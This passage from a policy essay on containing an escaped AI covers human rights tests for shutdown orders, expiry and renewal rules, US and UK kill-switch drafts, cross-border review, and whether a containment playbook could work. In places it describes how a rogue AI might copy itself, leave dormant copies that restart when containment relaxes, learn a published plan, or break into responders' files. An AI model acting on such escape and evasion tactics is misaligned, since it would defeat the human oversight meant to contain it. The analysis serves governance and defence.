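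- **After-action review** makes the decision-maker answer for the choice. Once the emergency is over, an inquiry establishes what happened and whether the evidence justified it.

An order that is proportionate when issued may stop being so if it stays in force for a year, and even an order that expires after 48 hours can cause a patient's death on the first night. A review can't undo the harm in either case, but an official who expects one will probably be more careful.

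### The legal tests

Human rights law already has tests for emergency measures. The main one is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds most countries. A state may derogate from the treaty, or temporarily set aside some of its obligations, when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the government has officially proclaimed it. The state may do so only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", and some rights, including the right to life, stay fully in force.

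Legal experts wrote more detailed guidance in the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions*, which the UN Economic and Social Council published in 1985. They were responding to abuse of emergency powers. In the introduction to its edition, the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists wrote that governments often declared emergencies without justification to repress people.

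Most containment measures would not need a derogation from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the Covenant already allows ordinary limits on rights such as freedom of expression. Under the Siracusa Principles, a limit is necessary only if it rests on a ground the Covenant recognizes, responds to a pressing need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state must use the least restrictive means that will achieve its purpose, and it has the burden of justifying them.

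A derogation is much harder to justify. The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone don't qualify. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) adds that ordinary restrictions are generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident.

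A government could therefore probably defend a 48-hour suspension of a few machines as an ordinary limit, but cutting off a national network might require a derogation. The Siracusa Principles bar derogation measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A model copying itself across borders could justify a derogation under that rule, but one that has only passed a capability threshold would not. The cost-benefit rule is a poor guide to when derogation is allowed, since it can justify action on a 2% chance that the threat is real, which is hardly a clear or imminent danger.

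These tests have limited legal force. The principles are guidance, not a treaty, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The Covenant binds states, so it doesn't directly cover a cloud provider that suspends a customer under a contract. A playbook would have to require those contracts to include the same tests.

### Cutting off a cloud region that hosts a hospital

Suppose copies of a suspect model are running on 40 machines in a cloud region that also holds a hospital's records, and officials want to order the whole region disconnected for 48 hours. Courts commonly divide the proportionality test into four questions, and the order fails the test if the answer to any is no.

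1. **Is the aim legitimate?** Stopping the copies from spreading is. Silencing a news site in the same region is not.
2. **Would the measure help?** It would if the copies are still there. If they left an hour ago, the order fails, however dangerous the model is.
3. **Is there no milder measure that would do?** If the provider can identify the 40 machines, it can suspend those, and the wider order fails. If it can't, it might still block outgoing traffic for everyone except the hospital.
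4. **Is the harm justified?** Officials must compare what the AI is likely to do with what 48 hours without records would do to patients.

The third question is difficult when the milder measure is also less likely to work. In the earlier example, suspending machines had a 0.4 chance of success and isolating data centers had a 0.5 chance. A lawyer could argue that only an equally effective alternative counts, in which case the milder measure would almost never be chosen. It seems better to ask, under the fourth question, whether the harsher measure's extra chance of success is worth the extra harm.

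The answer will often be to change the order. Suppose the hospital needs two hours to copy its most urgent records. If the AI's copies double every six hours, 40 copies would grow to about 50 during the delay, which is probably acceptable. If they double every 10 minutes, they would double 12 times in those two hours, and the delay would defeat the purpose. Declaring an emergency would not make this choice easier, because the right to life would still apply.

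Preparation would help more than any legal test. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize drastic containment when they know that society can survive it. A usable offline copy of its records makes a hospital safer in an ordinary outage and also makes containment easier to justify.

### When an order ends and when the power ends

An order, such as one suspending 40 machines until Thursday, needs its own expiry date, and so does an official's legal power to issue such orders.

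If orders expire but the power to issue them does not, the official can issue a new order whenever one lapses. The law can also stay in force after the technology that lawmakers had in mind is outdated, as section 706 of the Communications Act arguably has. If only the power expires, say after three years, a single order could last until then.

Orders should probably last days, and the powers to issue them a few years. A power could then expire during an emergency while the legislature is in recess, so the law should let existing orders run to their own end dates to keep the rogue AI contained.

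### Containment until the threat is gone

Gruetzemacher proposes that escalatory measures stay in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. A sunset clause conflicts with this rule if nobody knows by the expiry date whether the threat remains, because the clause ends containment that the rule would continue. If responders do know by then, they can renew the order or drop it.

His rule makes most sense for a system that leaves dormant copies of itself. In his example, a small program monitors the news and restarts the system when it finds signs that governments are relaxing containment. If the expiry date were published, the program could wait until that date without monitoring the news.

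But responders may never be able to prove that no copy remains. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the only surefire method is to leave some measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the computing and network equipment would also give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was close to existential. Measures meant to last "until verified" could therefore end when officials give up, without anyone having announced or justified that end date.

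Human rights law combines the two approaches. Under the Siracusa Principles, a derogation may last only as long as it takes to end the emergency, so its length depends on the threat. The state must also tell other countries at the start how long it expects the emergency to last. The Human Rights Committee requires a new notice if the state extends the emergency, but says governments have not always given one.

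Drafters of a playbook could reconcile the rules in at least three ways.

Renewing a short containment order should require fresh evidence, meaning a report on what investigators have searched since the last decision, what they found and what they still have to check. It should not require new misbehavior. A suspended system does nothing, so it produces no new evidence of danger, and officials would have to release it whenever the suspension worked.

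**A different body decides on renewal.** An official who shut down a hospital's software has more reason than a judge or a standing panel to insist that the danger was real. The panel would have to be reachable within 48 hours, and the rule would have to cover what happens if it doesn't decide. For most measures, the order should then end by default, perhaps after a single 24-hour extension in case an attack has cut the panel's communications.

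**A rising standard of proof.** Each renewal would require stronger evidence than the last. This stops an order from continuing out of habit, but its effect depends on how good the searches are. Suppose reviewers start out 50% sure that a rogue system is present, and investigators make one independent search during each 48-hour order. If a search has a chance *d* of finding a system that is really there, then after *n* searches that find nothing, the chance that one is present is

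(1 − *d*)^*n* / ((1 − *d*)^*n* + 1)

| Searches that found nothing | Good searches (*d* = 60%) | Poor searches (*d* = 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 42% |

If the standard for renewal stayed at 10%, good searches would end containment after six days. Poor searches would leave it in place, which is reasonable because investigators would have learned almost nothing. If the standard rose to 50% at the first renewal, reviewers would release the system in both cases. A rising standard therefore protects people against stubborn officials, but it also helps a system that hides well.

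The conflict is much less serious for narrow measures. A government could buy 40 suspect machines and keep them switched off forever. That would probably cost less than another day without the region, which would cost at least $1.2 billion at the rate of the 2025 AWS outage. The government could not keep the whole region off forever, so the broad part of an order most needs an early expiry date and a rising standard.

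An order could therefore narrow at each renewal. After 48 hours the hospital and other customers would get their service back, while the suspect machines stayed off or restarted in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode" for diagnosis. Responders could also restart machines in small groups at unannounced times before the deadline, so a hidden program could not rely on the published date.

### The American and British drafts

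Neither of the main shutdown proposals has an expiry date. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act with Alex Sobel's clause in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionality | The order must fit the "nature and immediacy" of the incident | No stated test |
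| Expiry of an order | None | None; the operator may restart after reporting and taking preventive steps |
| Expiry of the power | None | None |
| Outside check | A federal appeals court, if the company asks | The High Court, but perhaps only for enforcement action |
| Report to lawmakers | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate in each House |
| Preserved evidence | Model weights and activity records | Not specified, beyond incident reporting |
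| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it, with the same limit |

The American test compares the order with the incident, not with the harm the order would do. An order could be proportionate to a serious incident and still disable software that a hospital needs. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the draft doesn't repeat that duty for an emergency order. It also doesn't require the Secretary to try a milder measure first.

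The bill's audit has a similar gap, because the department checks whether the company obeyed but nobody has to check whether the Secretary was right. The report to Congress must describe the incident, the decision, the actions and the company, but it need not cover the effects on users. Nonpublic information that the company submits is exempt from freedom of information requests, which is sensible for security secrets but leaves outsiders with little to examine.

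Sobel's amendment is better on openness, since it would also require a report every six months on what might cause such emergencies. But its post-mortem covers the data center operator's failings, not the minister's. After a false alarm, an innocent operator would have nothing to fix, and the clause doesn't explain how its data center could reopen.

The British government's own bill would let ministers order "specific, proportionate steps" in a major cyber incident, including temporary network isolation, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. That wording is closer to the legal tests than the wording of either shutdown proposal.

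Secrecy could weaken review. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinize directions the government had redacted for national security. The minister said yes, but Spencer raised the answer again later in a point of order, so it had evidently not settled the matter. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that a major vote on the bill was due on November 24. The bill's text may have changed since.

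The Siracusa Principles call for an effective remedy for people affected by an emergency measure. Neither the American draft nor Sobel's amendment gives one to a hospital that loses its records, and this is the main way both fall short of the principles.

### What a review should do

Evidence for the review should be preserved before the emergency ends, because providers routinely erase and reuse machines. The provider should copy the suspended machines' disks and logs, and the developer should keep the exact version of the model. Investigators can then run the model again, as Anthropic did in its own review, and learn things they couldn't learn from the original log. A stored copy of a dangerous model is itself a risk, so the custodian should encrypt it, keep it offline, require two people to open it, and delete it when the review ends.

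Officials should also record what they knew when they gave the order, because a reviewer who has learned that the alarm was false will tend to think it looked false from the start. The panel should judge separately whether the order was reasonable on the evidence at the time and whether the system was really rogue. An official may have been right to act on a false alarm, or may have ignored good advice and got a good outcome by luck.

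The panel should also examine some decisions not to act. If only shutdowns lead to an inquiry, officials will learn that doing nothing is safer for their careers. OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its test continue deserved as much scrutiny as any shutdown.

Governments should appoint the panel in advance and include engineers, a judge and someone from a service such as a hospital. Members should have no ties to the office that gave the order, the developer or the cloud provider. They need the power to demand documents and access to the secret evidence.

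The public version can omit details such as an unfixed software flaw, but the panel should decide what to omit after hearing the government's objections. Otherwise the office under review could remove parts that embarrass it. A short factual statement within seven days and a full report within six months seem feasible. If some evidence must stay secret for longer, the report can give a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

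Compensation should not wait for the panel to rule on fault, because a clinic that loses two days of work loses as much from a reasonable mistake as from a careless one. The common fund for wrongly suspended machines could pay first, and the panel's findings could later determine which government or company has to refill it.

### Reviewing an action that crossed borders

Suppose a developer in California reports an escaped model, Singapore orders a local provider to suspend machines, and a hospital in Malaysia loses its records as a result. A Singaporean court could review the order but probably couldn't compel the developer to explain its report. An American inquiry could question the developer, but it would have no power to cancel Singapore's order. Malaysia would have very little of the evidence, even though the victims are there.

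Governments want more power to investigate abroad. The American bill would allow investigations outside the United States where the law permits, and the British clause that Smith describes would apply to AI companies anywhere. But a government using these powers would collect the evidence for itself, and it may be the government under review.

Sharing that evidence could be difficult. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a British amendment of October 19 would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The same package would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If the limit covers this kind of evidence, British officials might be unable to send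 it to a review in Singapore.

The Human Rights Committee can criticize a state's emergency measures, but it wasn't set up to investigate how a model escaped. A joint panel with one member named by each country involved looks more practical. The panel would write a single timeline from the preserved evidence, and each country's courts would then judge that country's order. If the original report was false, the country it came from would repay the others.

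The United States and China would probably accept less than this. An agreed technical timeline might be the most they could manage, and even that would require each to show the other some of its logs. A timeline would still be useful, because without it each government would go into the next emergency with its own account of the last one.

### An illustrative model clause

The following text is an illustration. It doesn't come from any bill or agreement, and its time limits are only starting points.

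A law on temporary containment orders could require each order to list the machines, accounts or addresses it covers, state the evidence, and explain which milder measures the authority considered and why they would not work. Before the order took effect, the authority would have to protect emergency health services or record why it could not. The order would end after 48 hours unless an independent panel renewed it, for up to seven days at a time. To obtain a renewal, the authority would have to report what investigators had searched and found, and show that the order still prevented more harm than it caused. Each renewal would have to release every customer whose service the authority could safely restore. The authority could keep suspect machines out of service for more than 30 days only by buying them at a fair price. The operator and the developer would have to preserve logs and model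 weights until the review ended. The authority would have to publish its reasons within seven days, and a review panel would have to publish its report within six months. Anyone who suffered loss and did not cause the incident could challenge the order and claim compensation, whether or not the authority was at fault. The power to issue orders would end after three years unless the legislature renewed it, but orders already in force would continue until their own end dates.

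The fourth paragraph would be the hardest to apply. If a week of searches found nothing, the panel would have to judge whether the investigators had been thorough or the system had hidden well, and the investigators' own account might be its only evidence. Giving the panel its own engineers would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and in an emergency most of them would already be working for the developer or the government.

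## Would a playbook work, and could it do harm

There are several arguments that a playbook would fail. One is that a rogue AI could spread faster than anyone could apply even a well-drafted containment law. Other arguments are that even an unused playbook would make matters worse, for example by making developers careless. A plan that often fails may still be worth having if it costs little, but one that makes escapes more likely may not be, even if it works fairly well.

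### Systems that spread faster than approval

Gruetzemacher, who wants governments to plan responses, concedes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. A playbook that relies on human decisions can't stop those, and automatic stops would help only where someone had already installed them.

Against slower systems, a fast response can make up for incomplete coverage. Suppose responders work in rounds. During each round the number of copies grows by a factor *R*, and at the end responders suspend a share *f* of them. The number of copies falls only if

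*f* > 1 − 1/*R*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a population must be immune before a disease dies out. If copies double every six hours, as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Length of one round | Growth during the round | Share of copies responders must suspend each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 1.4 times | 29% |
| 6 hours | 2 times | 50% |
| 12 hours | 4 times | 75% |
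| 36 hours | 64 times | 98% |

With 3-hour rounds, responders could miss most of the copies each time and still contain the AI, but with 36-hour rounds they would have to catch nearly all of them. By making the response faster, pre-authorization can therefore also let a plan succeed with fewer members.

The formula assumes that copies spread evenly between places the plan covers and places it doesn't. An adversarial system might detect where its copies keep disappearing and move elsewhere.

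### Copies outside the plan

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues that a hotline between two capitals suits only part of the problem. A few states hold all the nuclear weapons, in known places and under a chain of command, but most AI risk is much more scattered. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. OpenRouter's traffic may not represent AI use in general, but an emergency could easily begin with a Chinese model that a Brazilian company runs on servers in a third country.

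Copies could also run on privately owned machines that no cloud provider manages. Gruetzemacher's middle class of containment measures would work only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and he warns that a sophisticated system might spread across consumer devices. But he adds that a model split among many such devices might need too much computing power and respond very slowly. A plan that covered only data centers could therefore still force a large model onto much worse hardware. It would do less against small models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-center chip.

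If a government outside the plan chose to shelter the copies, members could do little except apply pressure and block traffic at their own carriers. But most governments would have their own reasons to act. China's national emergency plan already covers AI security incidents, so Beijing would plausibly stop copies that threatened Chinese people, though it might do less about copies that harmed only foreigners.

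No plan can guarantee that every copy of a rogue AI will be removed while some countries are not members, but a plan to reduce harm in member countries could still work.

### Openly released models

A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* quotes two researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who accept that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". They conclude that governments should prepare to respond to incidents as well as try to prevent them, but a critic could just as well conclude that responding is hopeless.

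Containment requires stopping only the copies of a model that are out of control, because a file on a hobbyist's disk does nothing until somebody runs it. Responders can stop those copies without the developer if they can find the machines running them. The critic would be right if containment meant deleting every copy.

The argument becomes stronger over time because incidents can recur. If a flaw in the weights made one copy go rogue, every other copy has the same flaw, and someone could soon start another. A playbook that contained 90% of such incidents would have only about a 35% chance of containing ten in a row. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If so, governments would need a standing service, like a fire brigade, rather than a plan for a single emergency. Even that would not be enough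 if incidents kept coming and a single failure was irreversible, because the service would eventually fail to contain one.

### National switches and entrenched systems

The British government objected that a kill switch could not reach models abroad, but this objection applies only to purely national plans. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the bluntest version of the argument, that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

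The hardest case for any playbook is a capable adversarial system that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer found no reliable technical tool against such a system. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, many players feared that American systems could be "fatally compromised" and wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

They also wanted a detailed plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots, according to Smith and colleagues. That shows what officials would want in a crisis, but not that the plan would succeed. Vermeer hopes planning would allow quick local responses, but these help mainly before the AI has become entrenched.

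Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Gates considers people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism the more immediate concern. He is right that a kill switch is not a complete AI policy. A bioterrorist may need only a model's advice, and would still have it after the model was switched off.

| Argument | When it defeats every playbook | What it defeats otherwise |
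| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread is too fast | Copies spread within minutes, or nobody notices them in time | Plans that seek approval during the crisis |
| Copies run outside the plan | The system can do all its harm from places no member can reach or block | Plans with few members, or plans that promise to remove every copy |
| Nobody can recall open models | Incidents keep recurring and one failure would be permanent | Plans that rely on the developer |
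| A national switch can't reach abroad | Never | Purely national plans |
| The system is entrenched | It controls what responders need in order to act | Plans that start late |

### False confidence

Having a playbook for a rogue AI may lead ministers to worry less about preventing one and developers to run riskier tests. Incentives to reduce AI risks are already weak. Peter Slattery, who helped run a survey of AI experts, told MIT Sloan that the people best placed to reduce these risks are not the most likely to suffer from them. He added that, because of competition, companies and governments have limited reason to slow down or invest enough in safety.

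The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the Trump administration still needs to prepare, even though it prefers innovation to restrictive regulation. It recommends a nimble approach that focuses on policymakers' awareness and a fast response. The advice is sensible, but a government that dislikes regulation could easily treat planning as a substitute for it.

Slattery and CNAS make arguments about incentives and policy, but they don't measure how people behave once they have a plan. If a playbook contains a share *e* of escapes, it does more harm than good once the carelessness it encourages makes escapes more than 1/(1 − *e*) times as common. A playbook that contains half of all escapes would do net harm if it more than doubled their number. One that contains 10% would do net harm if it made escapes just over 11% more common.

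So the less effective a playbook is, the less false confidence it takes to make it harmful, and the worst case is a weak playbook that everyone believes in.

Because his options are weak, Vermeer calls prevention paramount, which is the opposite of complacency. Realistic drills might persuade ministers that prevention matters most, provided the organizers report the failures. Regulators could also refuse to count the playbook as a safeguard when a developer asks to release a model.

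### What an adversary could learn from the plan

Gruetzemacher expects a sophisticated, power-seeking AI to anticipate containment and prepare countermeasures. Publishing the playbook would help it do so, because the system could learn how much suspicious activity triggers a suspension, how long the suspension lasts and which countries have not joined. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so a future system might learn the plan during training, before it escaped.

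But Gruetzemacher also thinks a credible threat of containment could deter such a system by making it less sure that an attempt to take control would succeed. The threat can deter only a system that knows about it, which is a reason to publish at least part of the plan. He also thinks preparing society to survive drastic containment would make the threat more credible.

Deterrence is unreliable because it works only on a system that weighs its chances and has something to lose by acting now. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take significant risks. The warning about publication and the hope of deterrence both depend on how a future system would reason, and experience with test agents looking for answers is weak evidence of that.

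Governments could publish the rules but withhold the contact lists, the search methods and the order in which responders would close escape routes. The playbook should still work if those details leak, because a capable system might get into the responders' files, as OpenAI's agents got into the company's stored secrets.

Some measures remain almost as effective when an adversary knows about them. Even if an AI knows that a technician can unplug its network cable, it can't plug the cable back in unless it persuades somebody to do it. A measure that works only as a surprise is much weaker, and a playbook should not depend on one.

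### Controls that attackers could seize

A switch that can stop many systems at once is also an attractive target for attackers. Vermeer describes the closest existing example, which comes from BGPSec, a scheme to make internet routing safer by letting networks check routing announcements with cryptographic certificates. The certificates depend on five regional registries. An attacker who stole a registry's keys or coerced its staff could forge announcements and redirect traffic. The attacker could also revoke certificates to make other networks reject a carrier's routes, so that its customers would seem to vanish from the internet.

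The danger is limited so far because few networks use BGPSec. In a 2022 survey of networks interested in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version, and the sample was not representative. The BGPSec example is evidence that central controls create weak points, though it doesn't show that anyone has exploited one. It is still more concrete than most of the evidence critics can offer against playbooks.

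New shutdown equipment could have similar weaknesses. Anyone who took over the secure channel proposed in the rejected British clauses might be able to shut down several data centers at once. Gruetzemacher's rule that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker would also let a saboteur cause an outage.

A playbook can avoid creating a master switch by giving permission to people who already control local ones, such as a cloud provider's duty manager, and requiring them to confirm each order through a separate channel. An attacker would then have to deceive many people instead of stealing one key. Confirmation would add some delay, which would usually be worth accepting for any order affecting more than a few machines.

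### Pressure to hide incidents

A developer that reports an escape could lose customers, face an inquiry and have its machines suspended. A playbook that requires a fast response to such reports could make staying silent even more attractive. As a hypothetical example, if reporting cost a developer $50 million and regulators discovered one in five hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $250 million for reporting to be cheaper on average.

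The developers' conduct in 2026 gives this worry limited support. Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper reported them, while OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs without that kind of prompting. None of them had a playbook to fear, so these cases can't show whether one would have made them more secretive.

Letting victims' reports trigger a suspension would also help here, because a developer couldn't prevent a response by staying quiet. A playbook could reduce penalties for a developer that reports early, while still letting people it has harmed bring claims against it.

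### The RAND Delphi study

Encouraging disclosure was also one of the few ideas that a RAND expert panel rated well. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy between January and February 2025. The experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to make a catastrophe less likely. The study used the Delphi method, so the experts answered in three rounds and could revise their views as they learned what the group thought.

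| How the panel rated them | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; government restrictions on particular actors; mandatory safety standards |
| Most of the 11 | Uncertain, both on whether the measure is desirable and on whether it is feasible |

By the end, the panel had become more skeptical that most of the categories were feasible. It also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that don't need the federal government, such as well-structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

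The growing skepticism is not good evidence against a playbook, because the study covered preventing catastrophic harm by changing developers' incentives, not whether anyone could contain an escaped AI. A measure that would work technically can also be infeasible because Congress won't pass it. And opinions may shift between rounds because people hear better reasons or because the group influences them.

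The results do bear on how governments could introduce a playbook. Compulsory shutdown equipment and drills resemble the mandates that the panel rated worst, while contracts among cloud providers are closer to the voluntary standards it preferred. If the panel is right that strong preventive laws are unlikely, there will be more incidents, which is a reason to prepare for them.

Twenty-four Americans gave these answers almost 18 months before the Hugging Face breach, and their views don't show what China or Europe would accept. Their forecast about Congress has held so far, since none of the shutdown or frontier AI bills is law. But the US government used an old export law to take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, so it may be able to act even if Congress passes nothing new.

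### Slowing development, safer laboratories and resilience

**Slowing development** would complement a playbook by giving governments more time to prepare and responders more time to build and rehearse their tools. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. Competition makes a slowdown difficult, so Slattery thinks treaties and other collective arrangements may be necessary. Even a complete pause would leave today's models running and would not recall published weights, so some ability to respond would still be necessary.

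Shutdown plans compete with a pause mainly for political attention. Lawmakers who have passed a shutdown bill may feel that they have dealt with AI and lose interest in a pause. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can handle advanced AI mainly through laws passed in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises instead. If they are right, planning for crises is a realistic use of officials' time, but if too many officials accept that view, it could become a reason not to try anything before a crisis.

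**Stronger safeguards inside laboratories** prevent some escapes and reveal others sooner. A playbook depends on them, since saving hours on approval matters little if a developer takes a week to notice the problem, as OpenAI did. Better monitoring at developers would probably improve a response more than further treaty drafting. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting model weights and strengthening safety culture alongside emergency preparation. Laboratory safeguards can't replace the playbook entirely, because they do nothing about a published model that someone else is running.

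**Resilience** means making infrastructure harder to take over and making society better able to cope without it. To make takeover harder, Gruetzemacher suggests that robots stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment that people control. Restarting a large power plant after an emergency shutdown would require two people to verify their identities on site. The aim is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system can't get around, so people don't have to outthink it.

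For the second purpose, he would start with food supplies, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Medicines and backup power are other priorities. These preparations would be much more widely useful than a containment plan, because they would also help in an ordinary cyberattack or a natural disaster.

Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI, which seems right for stockpiling food but less obviously right for redesigning robots and power plants. He admits that many of the measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide, so non-participating countries are a problem for resilience too. It is also unclear which organization could manage finding and closing every route to an irreversible loss of control.

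A playbook needs some of this resilience before anyone can safely use its stronger measures. The planning itself, which involves contact lists, contracts and drills, costs far less than rebuilding infrastructure. Security engineers are probably the scarcest resource. The same few people could be improving a developer's monitoring, protecting a power company or rehearsing a shutdown, and a government that assigned most of them to the playbook would weaken the defenses that reduce the chance of needing a shutdown.
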